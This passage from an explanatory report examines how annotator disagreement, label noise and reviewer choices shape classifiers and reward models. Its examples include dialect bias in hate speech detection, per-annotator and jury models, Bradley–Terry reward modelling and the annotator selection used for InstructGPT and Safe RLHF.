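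The members of Baltay and colleagues' panel graded the X-rays separately and then met to resolve their differences. Some images with identical sets of initial grades received different final grades, which hints that more than the initial opinions can affect the result. Someone may have noticed a detail in one image that was absent from the other, or the trainees may sometimes have deferred to the radiologist. The researchers have the initial grades, so they could check whether the trainees changed their minds more often than the radiologist did. They would need another source of truth, such as the patients' later scans, to find out whether deferring was a mistake.

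A better test would separate a person's arguments from their rank. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of four crowd workers discussed difficult items, and the researchers used the discussions to create guidelines for annotators who had never met the groups. Other annotators received extra context about the items, or no help. A researcher could use the same design but tell half the annotators that the guidelines came from the client, and the other half that they came from fellow workers. If the first half followed the guidelines more closely, the client's authority would be the likely reason, because the arguments would be the same.

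### What a second look can settle

Some of the radiologists' disagreements arose because someone had missed a finding, such as a subtle fracture. A colleague can often correct a mistake like this, or a swapped digit in an emissions table, by pointing it out. People can resolve such disagreements without anyone having more authority, provided that the person who saw the detail gets a chance to mention it.

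Radiologists also disagreed about thresholds and classification. Two people may see the same narrowing in a knee joint and differ over whether it is enough to count as disease. A more precise rule can make their labels consistent, but it does not change the condition of the knee. Much of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment was probably also about thresholds and classification, since detailed guidelines removed most of it.

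The emissions experiment shows that writing a rule down may not be enough. Annotators missed most of the errors that violated the definitions, even though they had the definitions in front of them. The same annotators caught most of the swapped digits, so they probably needed better training or a clearer rule, though a manager might suspect carelessness.

Disagreements over whether a post is racist or offensive are the most likely to last. Sap and colleagues used attention checks to exclude careless participants from their larger study, and the remaining participants' ratings still varied with their beliefs. However, these participants gave each rating only once and did not hear one another's reasons, so some might have changed their minds in a discussion. The panels of radiologists still differed on some findings after talking, so factual expertise does not always produce agreement.

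Some lasting differences between annotators may come from habit as much as from values. Öhman and colleagues compared three collections of emotion labels and found that annotators differed in how many emotions they were willing to assign and in how they distinguished between related ones. Annotators could also agree that a passage was sad but disagree about how sad it was. Öhman and colleagues call these patterns, not causes, because they analysed existing labels without changing the task.

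None of these experiments took the same annotators through every step needed to tell the causes apart. A researcher could ask two annotators who disagree to look at the item again, then show each what the other noticed, then clarify the rule, recording their answers after each step. Finally, the researcher could ask each annotator privately for their own opinion and promise that the answer would not affect their score. If the two still disagree, a reviewer who picks one answer is choosing between two views.

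## Experiments on how labels shape classifiers

To find out how a reviewer's choice between two answers affects an AI system, researchers train classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, on different labels for the same items and compare the results. Classifiers can learn well from labels with many random mistakes if there are enough labels, but they reproduce mistakes that annotators make consistently. Researchers have also trained models on each annotator's answers instead of a single label per item. These models represent dissenters better than ordinary classifiers do, although they are less accurate for people who often disagree with everyone else.

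### Random mistakes

Suppose that one label in five is wrong and the mistakes are random. An engineer is comparing two classifiers, one that misclassifies 5 per cent of posts and one that misclassifies 15 per cent, but can only check their decisions against the faulty labels.

The better classifier disagrees with a label when the classifier is wrong and the label is right (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04), or when the classifier is right and the label is wrong (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19). It therefore disagrees with 23 per cent of the labels. The same calculation gives 29 per cent for the other classifier, so the better one still comes out ahead. In general, if a share η of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with this share of them:

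η + (1 − 2η) × R

This figure rises with R as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random mistakes therefore preserve the expected ranking of classifiers, so an algorithm can still learn by looking for the classifier whose predictions differ least from the labels.

Detecting the gap between the two classifiers now takes more data, because it has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6 and chance can more easily obscure a smaller gap. The number of labels required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the engineer needs almost three times as many.

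Labelling more posts does not remove every effect of random mistakes. If 10 per cent of posts break a rule and annotators mislabel 20 per cent of posts at random, 26 per cent will be labelled as breaking it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). A classifier trained on these labels can still rank posts correctly from most to least likely to break the rule, but the probabilities it reports will be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even random errors can bias a trained model.

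### Mistakes that repeat

Chew and colleagues distinguish errors caused by ambiguous items, by annotators' stable tendencies, and by temporary lapses, such as those due to tiredness. Their example of a stable tendency is an annotator without medical knowledge who labels a true claim about vitamin D false each time it appears. As with majority voting, adding annotators reduces errors from lapses but not from a tendency that all annotators share.

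A hypothetical platform bans insults and has users who write in either a northern or a southern dialect. In each dialect, 10 per cent of posts break the rule. Annotators label every post correctly, except that they flag 20 per cent of the harmless southern posts. Out of 1,000 southern posts, they flag the 100 that break the rule and 180 of the other 900. They therefore flag 28 per cent of southern posts, compared with 10 per cent of northern posts.

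A classifier that fits these labels well will predict that southern posts have, on average, a 28 per cent chance of breaking the rule. Training it on a million southern posts instead of a thousand would make it reproduce the same wrong figure more precisely. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes more generally that systematic errors can mislead even in large samples.

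The effect on individual posts depends on which ones annotators flagged. If the 180 posts all contain a southern greeting that sounds rude to outsiders, and annotators always flag it, the classifier will give posts with that greeting a high probability and the platform will remove them. If annotators flagged the 180 haphazardly, the classifier cannot tell them from the rest and will give every harmless southern post a probability of 20 per cent. A platform that removes only posts above 50 per cent would then leave them all up, but one that sends everything above 15 per cent to a moderator would send every harmless southern post and no harmless northern ones.

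Testing the classifier on labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would disagree with 180 of the 1,000 southern labels and score 82 per cent, while one that copied the annotators' mistakes would score 100. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also warns that scores measured against faulty labels can greatly overstate a model's accuracy on correct labels.

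This assumes there is a sound basis for calling the 180 posts harmless. A post is harmless here if someone who understands the dialect would judge that it does not break the client's rule. If the client had banned the greeting itself, whatever the writer meant, the annotators would have made no mistakes and 28 per cent would be the correct rate.

Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. In a test described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers shifted ratings along a scale before training a model on them. The model did about equally well on clean data however strong the shift, because training could adjust the boundaries between ratings. Random errors did more damage. A shift that affects everything equally keeps the items in the same order, whereas flagging only southern posts moves them ahead of equally harmless northern posts. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled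 examples* (2025) suggests that random human slips are probably easy to fix and that errors linked to an item's content seem harder.

### African American English in hate speech data

The best-known evidence of this problem in real data comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined tweets in African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. One example was "I saw his ass yesterday", which in this dialect can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely available tool for detecting toxic language, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 per cent and the second less than 10 per cent.

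"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (2019) analysed two datasets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and about 100,000 in the other. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the smaller dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger one, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive". The correlation with hate speech labels was much weaker, and slightly negative in the smaller dataset.

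These correlations do not prove that annotators misjudged the dialect. The tweets in the smaller dataset came from a search that started with a list of hate speech terms, and some African Americans use words on such lists in a friendly way. The search could therefore have collected an unusual sample of tweets in the dialect.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller dataset called 46.3 per cent of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in English more typical of White users. For the label "abusive" in the other dataset, the figures were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent. The classifiers had learnt to associate the dialect with offensiveness and applied that association too widely, to tweets that annotators had labelled differently, so they were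 doing more than repeating annotators' decisions.

Overall accuracy would have suggested that the classifier trained on the smaller dataset worked better on tweets in African American English, for which it matched 94.3 per cent of the annotators' labels, than on other tweets, for which it matched 87.5 per cent. Annotators had labelled 77 per cent of that dataset offensive, so a classifier that called too many tweets offensive was seldom wrong.

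The researchers also ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets. The classifiers were more than twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it was in African American English. In a collection of tweets by users who had reported their race, they were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if the user was African American. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. The assumption seems reasonable, but judgments of a sample by people who speak the dialect would be stronger evidence.

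To test whether annotators' knowledge affected their labels, Sap and colleagues asked new groups of crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions drew attention to the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when workers were asked to consider the writer's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the instructions must have changed the labels, though some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show whether the new labels would make a classifier less biased.

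Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found a similar bias. Two of the three researchers had helped to create the smaller dataset that Sap and colleagues used. Because the two teams' results agree, a single unusual dataset is unlikely to explain the bias. But both teams compared tweets in different dialects, so neither could fully separate the effect of annotators' judgements from the effect of the choice of tweets.

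### Asking about features or about violations

Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing the labels and keeping the items the same. In their experiment with invented codes for clothing, meals, dogs and comments, people found fewer violations when asked directly whether an item broke the code than when asked only which features it had. Each of the four collections had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each method.

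The gap might have arisen because people who saw the code had more context. "High skin exposure" might mean something different at an office and at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, but did not show them the code. This group's labels still differed from the direct judgements, so context alone did not explain the gap.

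They then trained one classifier on the labels worked out from features and another on the direct judgements, and tested both on direct judgements of new items. The classifier trained on the feature-based labels was less accurate, by as much as if they had corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the labels at random or thrown away 50 to 95 per cent of the data. Yet the results of the two labelling methods differed by only about 10 to 20 percentage points on the average item. A consistent difference in labels can evidently do more harm than a similar amount of random error.

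For comments, choosing the right labels also helped more than using a larger model. Switching a small language model from feature labels to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the feature labels and moving to a larger model raised it by 2.1 per cent.

The direct judgements had an advantage in this test because they also defined the correct answers. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that an automated judge should reach the decisions people would reach. A client who wanted the code applied literally could instead treat people's leniency as the error.

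Balagopalan and colleagues' distinction also does not match the one between describing opinions and applying a rule. They regard even the detailed hate speech criteria that Röttger and colleagues gave annotators as questions about facts, because the annotators did not have to decide whether a post should count as a violation. A company that asks only whether posts meet its criteria may therefore train a classifier that is stricter than its own moderators would consider fair.

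### One output for each annotator

The classifiers described so far learn one label per item. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict each annotator's label. They pointed out that a majority vote can produce inconsistent labels even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose Ann and Bob always find a certain phrase hateful, and Cara and Dan never do. If Ann, Bob and Cara label one post with the phrase, the majority label is "hateful". If Ann, Cara and Dan label another, it is "not hateful". A model trained on the majority labels then gets contradictory examples of the same phrase.

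In their most successful design, shared layers convert the text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator turns these into a predicted label. Each output layer is trained only on the labels its annotator gave, but every label helps train the shared layers. If a single decision is needed, the system takes a majority vote of the predicted labels.

The researchers tested the new model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, usually three to a post. Its F1 score against the majority label was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier. It detected fewer of the hateful posts (60 per cent against 69) but was right more often when it flagged a post as hateful (59 per cent against 50). It took only about two minutes longer to train.

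Results for six emotions in Reddit posts were less clear. The new model did better than the ordinary one on joy and sadness and worse on the other four, but the ranges largely overlapped. Some of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and for some, their output layers had no examples of a particular emotion to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the model did better on four of the six emotions.

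In the hate speech data, the predicted votes were much more evenly split on posts where the model got the majority label wrong. A platform could therefore send posts with split predictions to a moderator, though the model also made a small but important number of mistakes when its predictions were near-unanimous.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the shortage of labels per person by grouping annotators who tended to agree with one another and giving each group its own output. For example, they sorted 11 people who had labelled the sentiment of posts in Nigerian Pidgin into three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models built on groups did better than those built on majority votes or on individual annotators.

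Both teams scored their models against majority labels, so their results show that keeping disagreement need not make a classifier worse at predicting those labels. The results are much weaker evidence of whether the models served the outvoted annotators.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person running the classifier choose whose answers count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280 who had described their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. A moderator chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and uses the median of the 100 averages as its verdict.

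The jury system predicted individuals' ratings more accurately than a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. Its average error was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury system's errors for these groups were 0.65 and 0.62. A classifier that learns a single answer can therefore predict some groups' views much less accurately than others', and keeping individual answers removed most of that difference.

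Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. On average, 13.6 per cent of the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's, and these tended to concern comments on which the original annotators had disagreed.

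The standard classifier was also a different kind of model, so some decisions might have changed even if the moderators had chosen juries that matched the original pool of annotators. Gordon and colleagues could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the jurors by running their own system with such a jury and counting how many decisions still differed from the standard classifier's.

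### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Later researchers have matched annotators more closely to the language they judge. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each comment for sexism. All three agreed on 65.9 per cent of the comments.

The researchers trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on the majority label, on the share of annotators who said "sexist", or with a separate output for each annotator. Averaged over the separate dialects, the three methods scored almost the same against the majority label, from 0.751 to 0.755 out of 1. Training on the share of votes brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on comments they disagreed about, but generally made the match worse on unanimous ones.

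Error rates were 30 to 45 per cent on contested comments and 9 to 23 per cent on unanimous ones, across models trained on majority labels and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which was given instructions and examples instead. Because there were only two possible labels, every "error" on a contested comment matched the label that at least one native speaker had chosen.

Models with similar scores also made different mistakes. The trained models tended to miss implied sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments. Of 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both trained models got right, 35 gave religious advice or told women to be modest. All three annotators had called 23 of these not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra had the same written definition of sexism as the annotators, so the definition alone was not enough to make it apply their standard. As in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, the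 model's judgements were stricter than people's own, though the reason may be different.

The study shows that plenty of disagreement remains when native speakers do the labelling. Unlike the 2019 research on African American English, it did not compare labels given to the same comments with and without knowledge of the dialect. The researchers also decided which native speakers to include. After some participants' labels in a pilot differed markedly from the rest, they required annotators to have been born in the relevant country, to live there and to hold its nationality. This was a sensible way to find people who knew the dialect, but it excluded emigrants, who might see a comment about women's roles differently.

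### People whose answers are hard to predict

A model trained on every annotator's answers may not learn them all equally well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets. They compared the methods' errors for each annotator with how often that annotator disagreed with others who had rated the same texts.

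The methods were less accurate for people who disagreed more. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by about 2.5 per cent of the squared width of the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

Annotators who had supplied fewer ratings were not significantly harder to predict, which suggests that a client cannot count on fixing the problem by asking dissenters for more labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues could not test this directly because they compared existing annotators without adding or removing anyone's data.

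Their finding may not show that the methods are biased against unusual opinions. An annotator who clicks at random will also disagree with everyone, and no method can predict random clicks. Researchers would need to ask annotators about some items twice to separate random clickers from consistent dissenters. If the methods still did worse for people who gave the same unusual answers both times, the case for bias would be much stronger.

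Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice when annotators disagree because a rule is unclear, but under managerial pressure they may agree because they have stopped giving their own opinions. The client would then learn less about what annotators think, even though predictions of their labels would become more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on the datasets' creators to ensure that labels reflected annotators' true judgements.

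### The platform still has to decide

One objection to all these models is that a platform still has to leave a comment up or take it down. Suppose a model predicts that 5 of 12 jurors would call "You lot ruin every neighbourhood you move into" hateful. The platform will leave the comment up if removal requires a majority, and take it down if removal requires only a third. Keeping the disagreement shows that the threshold is a choice, but someone still has to choose it.

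The objection is weaker when people can receive different answers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that one model could adapt its decisions to different value systems, so a forum for teenagers and one for comedians could use the same predictions with different rules. A filter that hides comments only from the user who switched it on could follow that user's standard. Neither approach helps when a site must show a comment to everyone or to no one.

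Sending divisive comments to a human moderator postpones the decision, and the model may be unable to identify them. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that none of their models could reliably identify divisive comments. The best did only slightly better than a simple model based on which words a comment contained.

Individual answers are still worth keeping because they make a decision easier to revise. A company with five votes for every comment can find out in minutes how many labels would change if two votes for "hateful" were enough. It can also check whether the comments it removes are mostly ones that a particular group of annotators considered harmless. If it had kept only the majority labels, it would have to pay people to label the comments again.

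But a client can control these models as firmly as it controls a reviewer, by choosing a jury that shares its views. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that platforms might blame the jury for their own decisions, and recommend that platforms publish the composition of any jury they use. Xu and Jurgens found that fairness tests of models that learn from disagreement mostly describe differences between groups, without establishing which differences are acceptable. The client cannot determine that by measuring error rates.

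### Comparing a correction with the original label

These experiments show that consistent differences in labels can change a classifier. Their labels came mainly from crowd workers or recruited annotators, and researchers either combined them by voting or kept them separate. None of the experiments compares an annotator's original label with a manager's correction, so they don't show whether managers change labels consistently or whether their corrections make a classifier better or worse.

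Some labelling companies already have the data to test how reviewers' corrections affect a classifier. At the centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited in India, the error log recorded the annotator's original label whenever a reviewer changed it. A researcher with such a log could train one classifier on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. A third, trained on the original labels with the same number of random changes, would show how much of the difference came from the pattern of the corrections rather than their number.

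The test labels would have to come from people other than the annotators and the reviewers who corrected their labels, because a classifier would have an unfair advantage if the same people had labelled both its training data and the test data. Who should label the test data depends on whether the labels concern facts, rules or values. For rules, people who knew the guidelines could judge the items without seeing the original or the corrected label.

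The researcher should also report results separately for the kinds of items that reviewers changed most. Suppose reviewers change 2,000 of 100,000 labels, and 1,500 of those changes are to the 3,000 posts that contain the southern greeting. Changing half the labels for those posts could be enough to reverse the classifier's decision on all of them, but its overall accuracy would move by no more than 3 percentage points.

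## How preference labels shape language models

Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels, a chatbot can answer a question in many ways, and its developer seldom has one correct answer to train it on. Developers therefore ask annotators which of two answers is better and train the chatbot on their choices. The usual method gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent disagreement between annotators. Developers also influence the choices before training begins by selecting the annotators, writing the instructions and answering questions about doubtful cases.

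### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Annotators then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.

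OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to produce a number instead of text. Whenever an annotator preferred one answer to another, training raised the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of all the annotators, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

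Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, which converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that an annotator will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in scores that fits a particular split:

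r_A − r_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem they have written. Answer A lists the poem's weaknesses, and answer B begins with praise. If annotators choose A 60 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The gap between the two answers' scores would be 0.41 if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten. It would also be 0.41 if 60 per cent of annotators always wanted frank criticism and the other 40 per cent always found it cruel. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will give A in both cases. Hardly anyone minds in the first case, but in the second, 40 per cent always get an answer they find cruel.

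InstructGPT's developers could rarely have seen contractors disagree about the same comparison, because they saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons. A reward model trained on such data can learn about disagreement only from different contractors' choices on similar prompts.

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which can make the result less extreme. If A and B were equally likely before training, and training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the odds of A against B become 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, the same rate at which annotators chose it. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 58 times as often as B. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to stop the model from over-optimising its score, not to give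 the minority a share of the answers.

### When annotators want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

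Suppose 80 per cent of the students are well off and each loses one unit because the extra information annoys them, while each of the other 20 per cent gains 20 units from learning about the grant. If the chatbot mentions the grant, students gain 3.2 units on average. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. If students had told the chatbot their family income, the reward model could have learnt to score the answer differently for each group.

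Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a more general result. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in effect, ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. It can go against the majority. For example, 60 per cent of annotators might rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent in the order B, C, A:

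| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. The choice of which answers to show annotators can therefore determine whose preference prevails, even if nobody interferes with the labels.

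The majority in this example could put A first by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Paid annotators probably have a stronger incentive to choose whatever their reviewer expects.

The method works better when hidden differences behave like random noise that affects every answer alike, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how much the choice matters to the person making it.

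Much disagreement between annotators is not random noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements arose from factors such as unclear requests or the style of the response. These disagreements are not necessarily clashes of values, and a chatbot could often resolve them by asking whether the user wants a short answer or a long one, whereas a single score favours one length for everybody.

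Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. When the new model scored each answer by the low end of its range, it did so for 13.4 per cent, and was only two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers.

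Using the low end of annotators' ratings gives objectors something close to a veto. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could make a chatbot useless for critiquing poetry if a few annotators hate all criticism.

### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. To choose them, the researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers, marking sensitive content and ranking the answers by quality, and looked for candidates whose labels agreed with theirs about 75 per cent of the time on both tasks. They also rated how well candidates answered sensitive prompts. Because they could not legally hire people by demographic group, they asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

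Selecting annotators by how often they agree with the developer's researchers can remove a minority view before training begins. Suppose a screening test has 100 comparisons, 80 with an obvious answer and 20 that depend on how blunt an answer should be. Every candidate matches the researchers on 72 of the obvious ones. Candidates who share the researchers' taste for bluntness also match them on the other 20 and score 92. The rest match them on none of those 20, score 72 and fail. If 60 per cent of candidates share the researchers' taste, the candidates split 60/40 on those 20 comparisons, but the annotators who pass all agree.

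The figures for InstructGPT don't suggest that selecting annotators had a dramatic effect. The selected annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the selected annotators did.

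In another test, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the excluded group with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had evidently learnt more than the quirks of a few individuals. However, all the annotators were contractors working for OpenAI, so the results can't show whether the company's instructions had led them towards the same preferences.

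The instructions did settle how annotators should weigh helpfulness to the user against truthfulness and harmlessness. When annotators produced the training data, they had to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked how to pick a lock, an annotator might have preferred detailed directions under the first rule and a cautious reply under the second, without any change of opinion.

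Researchers also answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, which let them settle doubts about labelling directly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They add that being paid, and who was paying, also influenced the annotators' choices.

OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They noted that many comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth and that low agreement made quality control harder. In such cases, a supplier has little to measure quality against except the client's choices.

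### Checking every batch

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter process at Peking University. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training with a reward model. About 200 people applied to label the data, and the project kept 70 whose answers matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answer keys.

The labelling company's quality team reviewed each finished batch against the researchers' standards. The researchers then checked at least 10 per cent of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels they checked. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. The quality team collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers, sometimes daily.

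Annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, much less often than these thresholds suggest. If two annotators each give the researchers' label on 90 per cent of the same items, they must agree with each other on at least 80 per cent. The gap may exist because the quality team corrected labels before the researchers saw them, or because the researchers approved any label they found reasonable. In the second case, the 90 per cent rule would have left more room for dissent than it appears to.

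Dai and colleagues chose not to require complete agreement among annotators, partly because of the cost and partly because requiring it could add the researchers' own biases to the data. They also reduced disagreement without overruling anyone, by asking annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When annotators had to combine the two in one ranking, they agreed only 61.7 per cent of the time, and the researchers approved less than 80 per cent of the labels they checked.

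Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then made the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score within a limit. They set that limit themselves, so the developer, rather than the annotators, decided how much helpfulness was worth giving up for safety.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well AI models grade answers, gives a more recent account of annotators' conditions. Three experts from an internal "data factory" in North America labelled each of 1,994 samples. The researchers report that annotators received training, reasonable quotas and continuous feedback instead of punishment, and acknowledge that the labels may reflect North American perspectives. Such feedback may make it easier to question a correction, but an evaluation project does not show how the largest developers now settle disputes over the preferences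 they train on.

### Training on different groups' preferences

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour some social groups' opinions over others'. Annotators may not be the cause, because a reward model starts as a language model that has already learnt from a huge amount of text. To measure the effect of annotators, researchers have to train copies of the same model on different annotators' preferences.

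In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that predict what people consider fair. They showed 1,000 crowd workers pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as members of two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. People whose education ended with high school were more likely than graduates to want both comments treated alike.

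Classifiers trained on different groups' answers performed differently on a common test, but the classifier trained on a group's answers was often not the best at predicting them. For non-White annotators, the classifier trained on White annotators' answers scored 58.4 per cent and the one trained on non-White annotators' answers scored 55.6 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent. Lerner and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of data and in the disagreement within groups may have contributed.

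The experiment also had too few personal opinions for training, so it used annotators' guesses about what the average American would think. It therefore shows that it matters whose guesses a developer collects, but it does not show whether a model trained on a group's own views would represent that group well.

Lerner and colleagues then combined the separate classifiers by majority vote, with one vote per group. The combined vote predicted the answers of eight of the nine broad groups significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the labels. Combining several models often improves accuracy anyway, so a comparison with classifiers trained on randomly chosen groups would show how much of the gain came from giving groups equal weight.

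In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. People using the same five-point scale disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers. The researchers trained seven small language models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model.

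Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants' by a similar margin. In each case, the better-scoring model was trained on the stricter group's ratings, which may explain the gap. Women had rated the answers as more toxic than men had, and liberal and White participants had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservative and Black participants had.

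Another model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores using one standard for every answer. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could therefore score lower for emotional awareness and still be the one Black users prefer. Asking members of each group to compare the trained models would test this.

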